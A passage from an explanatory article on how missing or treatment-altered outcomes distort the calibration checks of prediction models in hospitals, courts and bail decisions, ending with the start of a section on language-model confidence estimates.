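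The AUROC behaves in the opposite way. Removing ill patients at random doesn't change how the remaining ones rank against healthy patients, but removing the easy cases makes the ranking look much worse. A hospital therefore can't assume from a steady AUROC that selection hasn't changed its calibration figures. Weighting corrected every measure in these simulations, but Corbin and colleagues had themselves set the chance of seeing each outcome. A hospital has to estimate that chance from records, which usually leave out some of what the doctor knows.

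A hospital can sometimes find the missing outcomes elsewhere. Corbin and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within a year. The hospital may lose track of patients who don't come back, but it can look them up in a national death index.

### Heart models that ranked untested patients backwards

Selective labels can also damage a model during training. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that analyze electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models are meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood supply to the heart muscle. To confirm it, doctors must examine the coronary arteries with a catheter, which they do for only a small share of emergency patients. The data, from an urban hospital, covered 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterization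 and 65,854 with neither catheterization nor a stress test.

Schubert and colleagues trained three models on the catheterized patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The untested patients had no such outcome, so the researchers used a substitute, a major cardiovascular event within 30 days, and the AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478. The models tended to give higher scores to the untested patients who stayed well than to those who had an event, so the scores can't be calibrated for this group.

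Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose patients for catheterization. Some forms of the syndrome, notably unstable angina, can leave the ECG normal. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will usually order a catheterization only if something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood test. Catheterized patients with normal ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model trained on them learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger. This is wrong for most people with normal ECGs, who are never catheterized.

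In one of their simulations, 70% of cases left no trace on the ECG, and a hidden clinical sign strongly influenced who got tested. Patients with the most normal-looking ECGs had a 75% chance of disease if tested and a 14% chance if not. For those with the most abnormal-looking ECGs, the chance was 56% either way. A model that was perfectly calibrated on tested patients could therefore assign a 75% risk to untested patients with the most normal-looking ECGs, when only 14% of them were ill.

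The choice of training outcome greatly affected performance. Schubert and colleagues used data from a hospital in Chongqing to train separate models on different forms of the syndrome, then applied them to the untested American patients. Models trained on three kinds of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, while one trained on unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients with the lowest unstable-angina scores, 34.3% had an event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth with the highest scores.

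They also tried weighting in the simulation. Weights based only on the ECG changed nothing and left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights that included the hidden sign raised the AUROC to 0.638 and cut the Brier score from 0.325 to 0.183.

The evidence from real patients is harder to interpret than the simulation, because tested and untested patients were assessed by different outcomes. A major cardiovascular event can happen for reasons other than a missed coronary syndrome. Some untested patients may also have had very abnormal ECGs and been too frail for the procedure, which could add to the reversal. The results are still a strong warning against using a model on patients unlike those whose outcomes it was trained on.

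### When treatment prevents the predicted illness

Now suppose that every outcome is visible but doctors act on the predictions. A model monitors 1,000 patients and triggers an alert for 100 of them. Without the alerts, 40 of those 100 would fall ill. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of these illnesses, so the records show only 20 illnesses among the 100 patients. The alerts therefore appear to be right 20% of the time, even though 40% of the patients would have fallen ill without them.

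Machine-learning researchers call a prediction that affects its own outcome performative. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated doctors responding to alerts from an existing hospital warning model with an AUROC of 0.86. As treatment became more common and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell as low as 0.24, although its predictions hadn't changed.

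Ansari and colleagues derive a correction. Let A mean that a patient triggers an alert, D that the patient falls ill, and D₀ that the patient would have fallen ill if the hospital had no model. The calculation assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts. Patients without an alert then have the same illness rate with or without the model, so

P(D₀) = P(D₀ | A) × P(A) + P(D | no A) × P(no A)

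P(D) = P(D | A) × P(A) + P(D | no A) × P(no A)

The model's causal effect, CE, is the difference it makes to the overall illness rate. Subtracting the upper line from the lower one removes the patients without alerts:

CE = P(D) − P(D₀) = [P(D | A) − P(D₀ | A)] × P(A)

Rearranging gives the share of alerts that were right about the untreated future:

P(D₀ | A) = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

In the example, the model prevents 20 illnesses among 1,000 patients, so CE is −0.02. The model issues alerts for 10% of patients, and 20% of those patients fall ill. The corrected illness rate among these patients is 0.20 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.40.

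The hospital can't observe CE directly, because nobody sees what would have happened without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how much treatment helps and how much more of it doctors give:

CE = (effect on patients treated after launch × share treated after launch) − (effect on patients treated before launch × share treated before launch)

If treatment lowers a treated patient's risk by 20 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 5% to 15% after launch, then CE is −0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.02.

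The weak point is the estimate of how much treatment helps. Doctors treat the patients they are most worried about, so treated patients often start out sicker in ways the records don't show, which makes treatment look less effective than it is. If the hospital estimates a benefit of 10 points instead of 20, CE comes out as −0.01, and the corrected figure is 30% instead of 40%. The hospital must assume that it has recorded everything that influences both treatment and illness, and it cannot confirm this by testing its own data.

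The error matters less when the model can't increase the amount of treatment. If an intensive care unit is always full, for example, a model can change which patients get a bed but not how many. An error that is the same size before and after launch then cancels out.

The correction tracked the true values closely in a simulation with a million patients, but correcting is harder in a real hospital, where nobody knows the true effect of treatment. The method also handles only one prediction per patient and a simple alert. To correct a whole reliability diagram, the hospital would need to know how many illnesses treatment prevented at each level of stated risk. As long as doctors respond only to alerts, the outcomes of patients without an alert need no correction, so the hospital can check low probabilities directly.

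### When losing calibration is a good sign

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, draw a surprising conclusion about models that guide treatment. If such a model was calibrated before launch and stays calibrated afterwards, it has changed nothing that matters. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. A useful model changes outcomes, so its old probabilities stop matching them.

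Their proof covers a simple case with one yes/no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In a more complex setting, treatment could help some patients and harm others who had the same stated probability. These effects might cancel out, so a model could stay calibrated even if its use substantially changed patients' outcomes.

Losing calibration doesn't show that a model is helping, either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients because of the side effects. The centre uses a model to predict six-month survival and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

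Suppose that when everyone got radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survived six months and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours did. After the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, survival in that group falls to 25%. The model now separates the two groups better, so its AUROC rises even though patients die sooner. Calibration does show that something has changed, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 25% survive. But the centre can't tell from the miscalibration whether the cause is the model, the patients or its own policy. If it recalibrates the prediction to 25%, withholding treatment will look even more reasonable.

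### Why recalibrating on the raw record does harm

In the earlier example, the model gave 100 patients a 40% risk, and the hospital sends an alert for any risk above 30%. With the extra treatment that followed the alerts, only 20 fell ill. A data team sees this result and recalibrates the model to 20%. The alerts and the extra treatment stop, and 40 of 100 similar patients fall ill the next year. The team then sees that the estimate is too low and raises it back to 40%. If this cycle repeats, 20 people who could have stayed well fall ill every second year.

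Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analysed this cycle mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When a hospital repeatedly refits a risk score to outcomes that the previous score influenced, the score can alternate indefinitely between two values. This happens when a small change in the stated risk has a large effect on what happens to patients, as it does near an alert threshold.

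If doctors respond more gradually, the score can settle. Suppose the risk without extra treatment is 40%, treatment halves it, and doctors treat a share of patients equal to the stated risk p. The observed rate is then 0.4 × (1 − p/2). Starting from 40%, successive updates give 32%, 33.6% and 33.3%, and the score stays there. It is then calibrated in the sense that it matches what happens to patients when doctors use it. But a doctor who reads 33% as the risk without extra treatment will underestimate that risk. Liley and colleagues also show that a score that has settled doesn't generally lead to the best use of treatment. A hospital should therefore state whether a probability means the risk before or after doctors respond to it.

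Refitting a whole model can do more damage than adjusting its probabilities. Liley and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Doctors learn this from a model and take patients off the drug, so admissions fall. A new model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions would underestimate the drug's danger. Liley and colleagues make the same point about flu vaccination, which can reduce cases so much that it appears unnecessary in a naive risk assessment.

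Updating a model on the raw record is safe if nobody acts on its predictions. For example, a hospital can update a surgical risk score in the ordinary way if doctors use it only to inform patients, not to decide on surgery. A hospital that is unsure whether predictions are changing outcomes can use the test described in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which involves deliberately intervening in a number of cases and gives a yes or no answer. The hospital can repeat the test from time to time, since doctors may come to rely on the model more or less than they did at launch.

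### What it costs to learn the untreated risk

The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and observe their outcomes. Corbin and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three models that predict the results of laboratory tests. Doctors received an alert when a test wasn't worth ordering because its result was predictable, and if they skipped the test, its result was missing from the data. Without a correction, the AUROC appeared up to 20% lower than it was. Corbin and colleagues withheld a random 5% of alerts and counted each of those cases 20 times, which recovered the true value. Withholding fewer alerts made the estimate less precise.

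Withholding that kind of alert leads at worst to an unnecessary blood test, but withholding a warning of serious illness does much more harm. In the running example, 40% of alerts are right and treatment prevents 20 illnesses per 100 alerts. Estimating the 40% to within ten percentage points requires withholding 3.84 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.1², or about 92, alerts, and about 18 of those patients would fall ill avoidably. Estimating it to within five points requires withholding 369 alerts, which would lead to about 74 avoidable illnesses. If the hospital withholds 5% of its alerts, it has to monitor about 74,000 patients to reach 369 withheld alerts.

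Ansari and colleagues add that the ethical objection grows once doctors rely on a tool and it becomes part of standard care, because patients without its output may get less attention than they otherwise would. Doctors still use their own judgment when the output is withheld, so those cases show the risk under ordinary care without the model, not the risk with no treatment at all. Risk under ordinary care is usually what the developer trained the model to predict.

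A hospital could instead pause the treatment programme for everyone, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) point out in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that this leaves the staff who run it without work. A randomized trial treats as many patients as before and still provides an untreated group. Chen and colleagues also developed a way to use data from the treated group, by giving more weight to treated patients who resemble those who would have fallen ill without treatment. This gets more information from an expensive trial, although they tested the method on AUROC and not on calibration.

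Without randomization, the hospital has to rely on patients whom doctors happened not to treat. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that leaving out treated patients gives correct results only if treatment is unrelated to other risk factors, which is rarely true. The alternative is to weight each untreated patient by one over their chance of going untreated. This has the same weakness as weighting for selective tests, because it works only if the hospital has recorded the reasons for treatment. It also fails completely if treatment follows a fixed rule. Chen and colleagues note that hospitals often use such rules, for example offering follow-up calls to every patient above a certain risk score. This leaves no untreated patients above the cutoff to weight.

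A fixed cutoff makes another method possible. If alerts start at 30%, patients with a stated risk of 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only those at 31% trigger an alert. The size of any sudden drop in illness at the cutoff therefore estimates how much the alerts help. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts this method to models that hospitals keep retraining. The method assumes that nobody changes a patient's data to get them over the cutoff, and it measures the effect of being assigned treatment, which some patients may not receive. The result applies mainly to patients near the cutoff, who may benefit less than those at very high risk.

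Many hospitals will prefer to track whether patients do better after launch, because this is cheap and measures what matters most. But it provides little evidence about whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Patients may do better because flu season ended, or no better because doctors ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment to offer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives a random subset of caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. Such a trial measures whether the model helps patients. If the hospital also runs the model on the other caregivers' patients without showing anyone the predictions, it can check calibration on outcomes the model didn't alter.

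For a model whose alerts lead to effective treatment, the best time for such a trial is at launch, when nobody depends on the tool yet and the hospital often can't introduce it everywhere at once. But the results will become outdated as care changes, and repeating the trial later means taking the tool away from people who use it.

### Calibration drift in working hospitals

Hospital models also lose calibration when equipment, patient populations or record-keeping practices change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews the evidence, including a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models continued to separate high-risk from low-risk patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed rates.

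In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked four AI systems in a large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months after launch. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their alert thresholds during that time. The table shows the AUROC and the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.71, a tenfold difference between two patients' predicted odds of illness corresponds to about a fivefold difference in their actual odds.

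| What the system predicts | Outcome delay | Slope before launch, in months 0–5, and later | AUROC before launch, in months 0–5, and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| Sepsis within 6–12 hours | 3–14 days | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| A diagnosis in a specialist clinic | 2–8 weeks | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
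| A bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of the intensive-care and sepsis systems fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have seen little change. Predictions also became too high on average in all four systems, as measured by the calibration intercept.

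Kopanitsa found that calibration was worse when more of a system's inputs were missing or late, which points to changes in how staff entered data. But successful treatment would also make predictions look too high. The two systems whose calibration declined most steeply both prompted staff to act quickly, one through a list of patients to escalate and the other through live alerts. Calibration declined less in the clinic system, which had no interrupting alerts. The recorded outcomes and missing inputs are not enough to determine how much of the decline was real drift and how much was due to doctors preventing illness. Recalibrating the sepsis system on these records might therefore correct an error or remove a useful warning.

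A model can stay roughly calibrated for years. In *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For two and a half years, the number who returned stayed roughly in line with the predictions. In the last year, it may have begun to fall below them. Davis and colleagues note that the apparent drop could reflect worsening calibration or better care, and that the records leave out patients who went to a different hospital.

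The other model predicted suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In its first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one for whom the prediction came true. In February 2021 that number rose to 136. The hospital had just started using the model on a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the number was still only 22. Retraining the model in response to the overall figure would have been a mistake, because it was working about as well as before for the patients it was built for.

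### Tasks where nearly every case gets an answer

Some medical predictions avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues use a dataset of 15,806 patients with urinary tract infections. A laboratory had tested each patient's bacteria against four types of antibiotic. A model can predict whether an infection will resist each drug, and the laboratory results show whether each prediction was right, even for drugs the doctor didn't prescribe. The prescription can't change the results, because the laboratory tests a sample the patient has already given.

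When a pathologist examines every biopsy slide that a model reads, the model's prediction doesn't determine which slides the pathologist sees, and it can't change whether the tissue contains cancer. If the pathologist reads each slide before seeing the model's output, the hospital gets an independent diagnosis for every case within days. It can use those diagnoses to recalibrate the model, much as a weather service uses rain gauge readings to recalibrate its forecasts.

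Death within a year is nearly as easy to record, given a good national registry, but treatment can alter it. If a model predicts death to help families plan, the hospital can use the registry directly. If doctors use the same model to decide who gets intensive treatment, the hospital will have complete outcomes but still won't know what would have happened to the treated patients without that treatment.

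Which outcomes a model gets can depend more on how a hospital uses it than on its field. The slide-reading model gets an answer for every biopsy, but a model that decides who needs a biopsy gets answers only for the patients it selects. Mammograms, for example, can miss invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer that doctors may find through other scans or symptoms. Schubert and colleagues warn that a model trained on biopsy results could learn from such cases the same false lesson that the heart models learned from normal ECGs. To check for this, a hospital would have to follow the women who didn't have a biopsy and record who later developed cancer.

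## Law: cases that settle and defendants who are never released

In law, a missing outcome is often one that never happened, because the parties settled or the defendant spent the months before trial in jail. Searching other records, which sometimes works when a hospital loses track of a patient, can't recover these outcomes.

How much feedback a legal AI system gets depends on what it predicts. A forecast of how a lawsuit will end can be checked in almost every case if settlement counts as an ending, but a forecast of who would win at judgment can be checked only in cases that reach judgment. A forecast that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime can be checked only if the defendant is released, and even then many crimes go undetected.

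A claim that a reading of the law is correct, such as "this clause doesn't bar the lawsuit", may never resolve. A lawyer can turn it into a forecast that a particular court will accept the reading, which resolves if the court rules on the point. The ruling doesn't establish that the court was right, unless one agrees with the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 defined the law as a prediction of what courts will do. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long debate over how many cases are "hard", meaning that the law doesn't determine the result. In such a case, it is unclear what 80% confidence in a reading would mean. Most everyday legal questions, such as whether a landlord may keep a deposit, never reach a court.

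### Lawyers predicting their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked American lawyers to pick a case they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers named the minimum outcome they would count as a win and estimated the probability of achieving that or better. After the cases ended, the researchers compared the results with these goals and also asked the lawyers whether they had achieved them.

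| Lawyers acting for | Number | Average probability | Achieved the goal | Said they had achieved it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiffs | 182 | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendants | 155 | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| The prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% | 77% |
| Criminal defendants | 65 | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% | 66% |

The lawyers' probabilities were too extreme at both ends. The 65 lawyers who gave 45% or less estimated a 27% chance of success on average but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who gave between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated. The 254 lawyers who gave more than 65% were overconfident, and the gap between their estimates and their success rate grew as their confidence rose.

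More experienced lawyers were no better calibrated. Lawyers with up to ten years in practice gave themselves an average 65% chance of achieving their goals and achieved them 57% of the time, while those with more than ten years gave themselves 63% and achieved them 55% of the time. Asking lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before they gave a probability didn't improve their calibration either.

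The last column of the table suggests one reason why lawyers learn so little from experience. Lawyers remembered succeeding 66% of the time, so a lawyer relying on memory would conclude that a 64% forecast had been about right. Of the 208 who missed their goal, two thirds were pleased with the result. A law firm that wants useful feedback should write down the goal at the start and have someone else judge whether it was met. Even then, the lawyer can affect the outcome by working harder or accepting a lower settlement.

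The study also lost 331 of the 859 lawyers who made a forecast, because courts postponed their trials past the end of the study. The missing cases may have been harder to predict. Lera and colleagues found that long lawsuits are less predictable than short ones from the first filing onwards. Someone who checks a legal AI system a few months after launch will therefore see mostly the easier cases.

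### What judgments reveal about cases that settled

In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave an influential account of which disputes go to trial. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects to gain $60,000 from a trial after costs, and so will accept any offer above that. If the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 60%, the defendant expects a trial to cost $70,000, so the two can settle for anything between $60,000 and $70,000. If the defendant puts the chance at 45%, the most the defendant will pay is $55,000, and they go to trial. Leaving aside the cost of settling, trial follows when

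(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > combined cost of a trial

Both sides can usually recognize an overwhelming case, so their estimates of the outcome differ enough to prevent a settlement mainly when the case is close. Cases that go to trial should therefore be closer than those that settle, and in the simplest version of the theory, plaintiffs win about half of trials.

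This kind of selection can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose a system gives plaintiffs a 90% chance of winning in each of a group of cases, and they would win 90% of them if all of them went to trial. The few that do reach trial may be those in which the defendant knows of a weakness in the plaintiff's case that isn't in the court file, and plaintiffs might win only 60% of those.

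Steven Shavell argued in 1996 that the selection of cases for trial could produce any rate of plaintiff victory. For example, if only the defendant knows whether it was careless, careless defendants may accept a settlement offer that careful ones refuse, and plaintiffs will lose most trials. According to Lera and colleagues, studies of real cases support the idea of selection but not a uniform 50% win rate.

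Their own data don't fit the theory neatly either. The theory predicts that clear cases settle most readily, but only about a quarter of the filings with the most certain forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third for the least certain forecasts. Many clear cases may end without a real contest, because the defendant never responds or the court dismisses a weak claim. The measure itself also produces part of the pattern, since a forecast that puts nearly all its probability on a win or a loss leaves little for settlement.

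Because the direction of selection is uncertain, an auditor can't assume that settled cases were stronger or weaker than the others, but can calculate bounds. Suppose a system gives the plaintiff a 70% chance of winning at judgment in each of 100 cases. Forty settle, and plaintiffs win 36 of the other 60. The true rate is 36% if plaintiffs would have lost all 40 settled cases, and 76% if they would have won them all. The range is 40 points wide because 40% of the outcomes are missing. The observed rate of 60% suggests overconfidence, but a true rate of 70% is still possible.

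By the same arithmetic, the share of all 859 lawyers in the study who achieved their goals could be anywhere from 32% to 76%, so the study shows overconfidence only among lawyers whose cases ended in time to be counted.

An auditor can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on how much the missing cases differ from the observed ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) sets this limit in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the example, the odds of winning at judgment are 36 to 24, or 1.5. If the odds in the settled cases were between half and twice that, plaintiffs would have won 43% to 75% of them. The overall rate would then be between 53% and 66%, and the system's 70% would be overconfident. For 70% to be right, plaintiffs would have had to win 34 of the 40 settled cases, with odds nearly four times those in the judged cases. The data cannot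 confirm the limit, but stating it lets people who know the cases dispute it.

Sometimes the missing outcome exists and someone can pay to find it. Mansouri developed a way to choose which outcomes to look for first and tested it by hiding known loan repayments. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, while choosing at random removed 16%. A law firm could use this approach to decide which confidential settlements to ask about, but it could not learn what the verdicts would have been, because those cases ended without one.

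### Counting settlement as an outcome

Lera and colleagues avoided the problem of missing verdicts by predicting whether a case would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. Their data covered 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states. A language model extracted facts from each filing, and a second model used only the facts on file at that point to estimate the probability of each outcome. The researchers trained the second model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest.

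The outcome the model rated most likely was correct for 61% of the filings, compared with 45% for always predicting settlement. When the model gave a win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a loss a probability that high, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one filing in twenty got such a confident forecast, but those forecasts could help an insurer decide how much money to set aside.

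The test set's 143,444 filings provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each case had about seven filings, all sharing one outcome. Accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained the model in some states and tested it in others. The outcome records are also flawed, because many private settlements appear in court files only as dismissals, which the researchers counted as losses for the plaintiff. They recorded settlements in 34% of cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the rate at about two thirds. A defendant who takes a 95% chance that the plaintiff loses to mean a 95% chance of paying nothing could therefore be badly wrong.

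Counting settlement as an outcome alongside winning and losing means every finished case can be used to check the forecast, but the forecast no longer gives the chance of winning at judgment. Suppose the model gives a case a 45% chance of settlement, 35% of a loss and 20% of a win. A plaintiff offered $60,000 wants to know the chance of winning if they refuse and go on to judgment. Dividing 20 by 55, the combined chance of a win or a loss, gives 36%. But that is the win rate for similar cases that didn't settle, which may differ from this one in ways the file doesn't show. The forecast also doesn't distinguish a $5,000 settlement from a $5 million one.

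For many clients, a more useful outcome to predict would be an amount, such as "the plaintiff will receive at least $60,000 within two years". Like the minimum goals that the lawyers set, this prediction can be checked whether or not the case settles. But the result still depends partly on which offers the plaintiff accepts, so the plaintiff can't use the prediction to decide whether to accept one.

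### Defendants who stay in jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can await trial at home. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied these decisions in New York City. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. If judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 38%, depending on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed a court date.

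The researchers trained a model on the released defendants, and its predictions closely matched the observed rates across most of the range. For the riskiest 1% of defendants, it predicted that 62.6% would miss court, and 56.3% of those released did. This is good evidence that the model is calibrated for people like those whom judges release, but much weaker evidence for the people they jail, because a judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the data.

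Court records can hide the problem, because a defendant in jail nearly always appears in court. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examined 90,732 cases from Pennsylvania. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail missed court, so a model trained on the raw record would learn that they were the safest of all. The researchers compared five ways of handling such cases:

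- keep the record as it is
- assume that every jailed defendant would have missed court
- leave the jailed defendants out
- leave them out and give more weight to released defendants who resemble them
- copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants

The choice of method changed the predictions, sometimes more than switching to a different type of model did. Each method relies on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

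*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set bail that the defendant can't pay. The defendant then stays in jail even though the judge was willing to allow release, so which outcomes are missing depends on defendants' finances as well as on judges' views of risk.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many people they release, and this provides some of the missing information. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, developed a comparison that Kleinberg and colleagues also used. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. An algorithm can compete with the strict judge as follows:

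1. Take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the algorithm's predictions and remove the ten riskiest, as if the algorithm had jailed them.
3. Count the missed court dates among the other 80. If seven of the ten removed defendants missed court, 11 missed dates remain, which beats the strict judge's 14.

The procedure does not require outcomes for jailed defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues divided New York judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The next group released 6.6 percentage points fewer and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Jailing the same number of extra people, starting with those at highest predicted risk, would have cut missed dates by 20.1%.

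That result concerns ranking, so it is evidence of discrimination and not of calibration. To check calibration, an auditor can look at the difference between the judges:

(18 − 14) / (90 − 80) = 40%

The lenient judge released ten more people and had four more missed dates, so about 40% of the extra ten missed court. The auditor can use the same subtraction to calculate their average predicted risk and compare it with 40%. A risk score is most likely to matter for borderline defendants like these, whose release depends on which judge they get.

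The comparison assumes, among other things, that the judges hear similar cases. In New York, the judge on duty largely depended on the day and the courthouse, and Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that lenient judges got different kinds of defendants. The comparison also assumes that judges affect court attendance only through the decision to release. That assumption could fail if some judges set higher bail, which gives defendants more reason to return.

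The 40% figure is valid only if the strict judge would also jail everyone whom the lenient judge would jail. Judges who differ in skill can violate this condition. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example from civil liability with 600 negligent people and 400 careful ones. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the careful liable, and another finds 330 and 180 liable. The first judge holds 80 more people liable, but 240 more negligent people, so the same calculation would imply that 300% of the extra 80 were negligent. This result is obviously impossible, but a smaller difference in skill could produce a wrong figure that looks plausible.

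For their ranking test, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that, among released defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient and strict judges were equally risky on average. If lenient judges are better at spotting dangerous people, the algorithm gets credit for their skill.

Applying the ratio to all defendants, not just borderline ones, requires a stronger assumption. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that the ratio also gives the risk for all defendants with the same recorded characteristics if, roughly, the hidden facts that make a defendant's release depend on the judge are unrelated to the hidden facts that affect the outcome. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, and it fails in the example. The ratio would imply that 40 of every 100 defendants would miss court,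 but the lenient judge saw 18 miss court and jailed only ten, so at most 28 would.

They therefore also derive bounds on the rate. The strict judge's record alone is consistent with a rate from 14% to 34%, and the lenient judge's with a rate from 18% to 28%. Because the two judges hear similar cases, both ranges apply, and the narrower one is the better estimate. A judge who released nearly everyone would narrow the range further.

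Some defendants stay in jail whichever judge they get. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Comparing judges therefore can't show what such defendants would do if released. The paper suggests treating the experts' unanimous decision as the outcome, which may be sensible for training if the experts are right. But an auditor who scores a system this way measures its agreement with judges, so the system will be marked correct when it repeats a mistake that all judges make.

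### Why rearrest is not the same as reoffending

Courts record missed court dates fairly reliably, but nobody has a full record of crimes. Systems that predict reoffending usually learn from arrest records, which leave out crimes that the police never solve and include innocent people.

Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new crime. Police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, and arrest nobody by mistake, so the rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A system that predicts these rates has a perfect reliability diagram in both neighbourhoods, but it understates the risk of a new crime in both and makes one look twice as dangerous as the other. Adding data could make this worse. A model without neighbourhood data would predict 7.5% for everyone, which is also too low but treats equal risks equally. *Risk scores, label bias,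 and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this problem and challenges the common view that a risk model should use all available data.

The choice of outcome also affects how people should read published results. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could reduce "crime" by 24.7% without jailing more people, but in their New York analysis "crime" normally means missing a court date. They chose this outcome because New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. They report rearrests separately: 25.8% of released defendants were rearrested, while 15.2% missed court.

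A court that buys a risk score should ask which recorded event the percentage refers to. If the event is rearrest, the vendor can check calibration against police records for everyone who was released. To turn that percentage into the chance of a new crime, the court would also need to know what share of offenders the police catch in each area, which arrest records don't show.

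## Language-model assistants: ratings, accepted work and passed tests

Usually nobody records whether a chatbot's answer was true, whereas court records show whether a released defendant returned to court. Users often can't check an answer themselves, because they tend to ask about things they don't know, such as which medicines are unsafe to combine. Companies collect plenty of data on how people react to answers, but most of it doesn't show whether the answers were correct.

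An assistant's 80% confidence estimate could be the chance that an answer is true, that the user will like it, or that a piece of code will pass its tests. Each is checked against a different outcome, and a system can be calibrated for one and badly overconfident about another.

### Where an assistant's probabilities come from

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. This works less well in free text, because the probability is split among the many ways to phrase the same fact. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model that reasons before answering has typically committed to an answer by the time it writes it down, which inflates the token probabilities.

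In 2023 OpenAI published charts showing that GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining on a large body of text, but less so after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is an old model and many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities.

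The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, but the scores can be uninformative. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models answering long scientific questions repeatedly gave the same few scores, most of them high.

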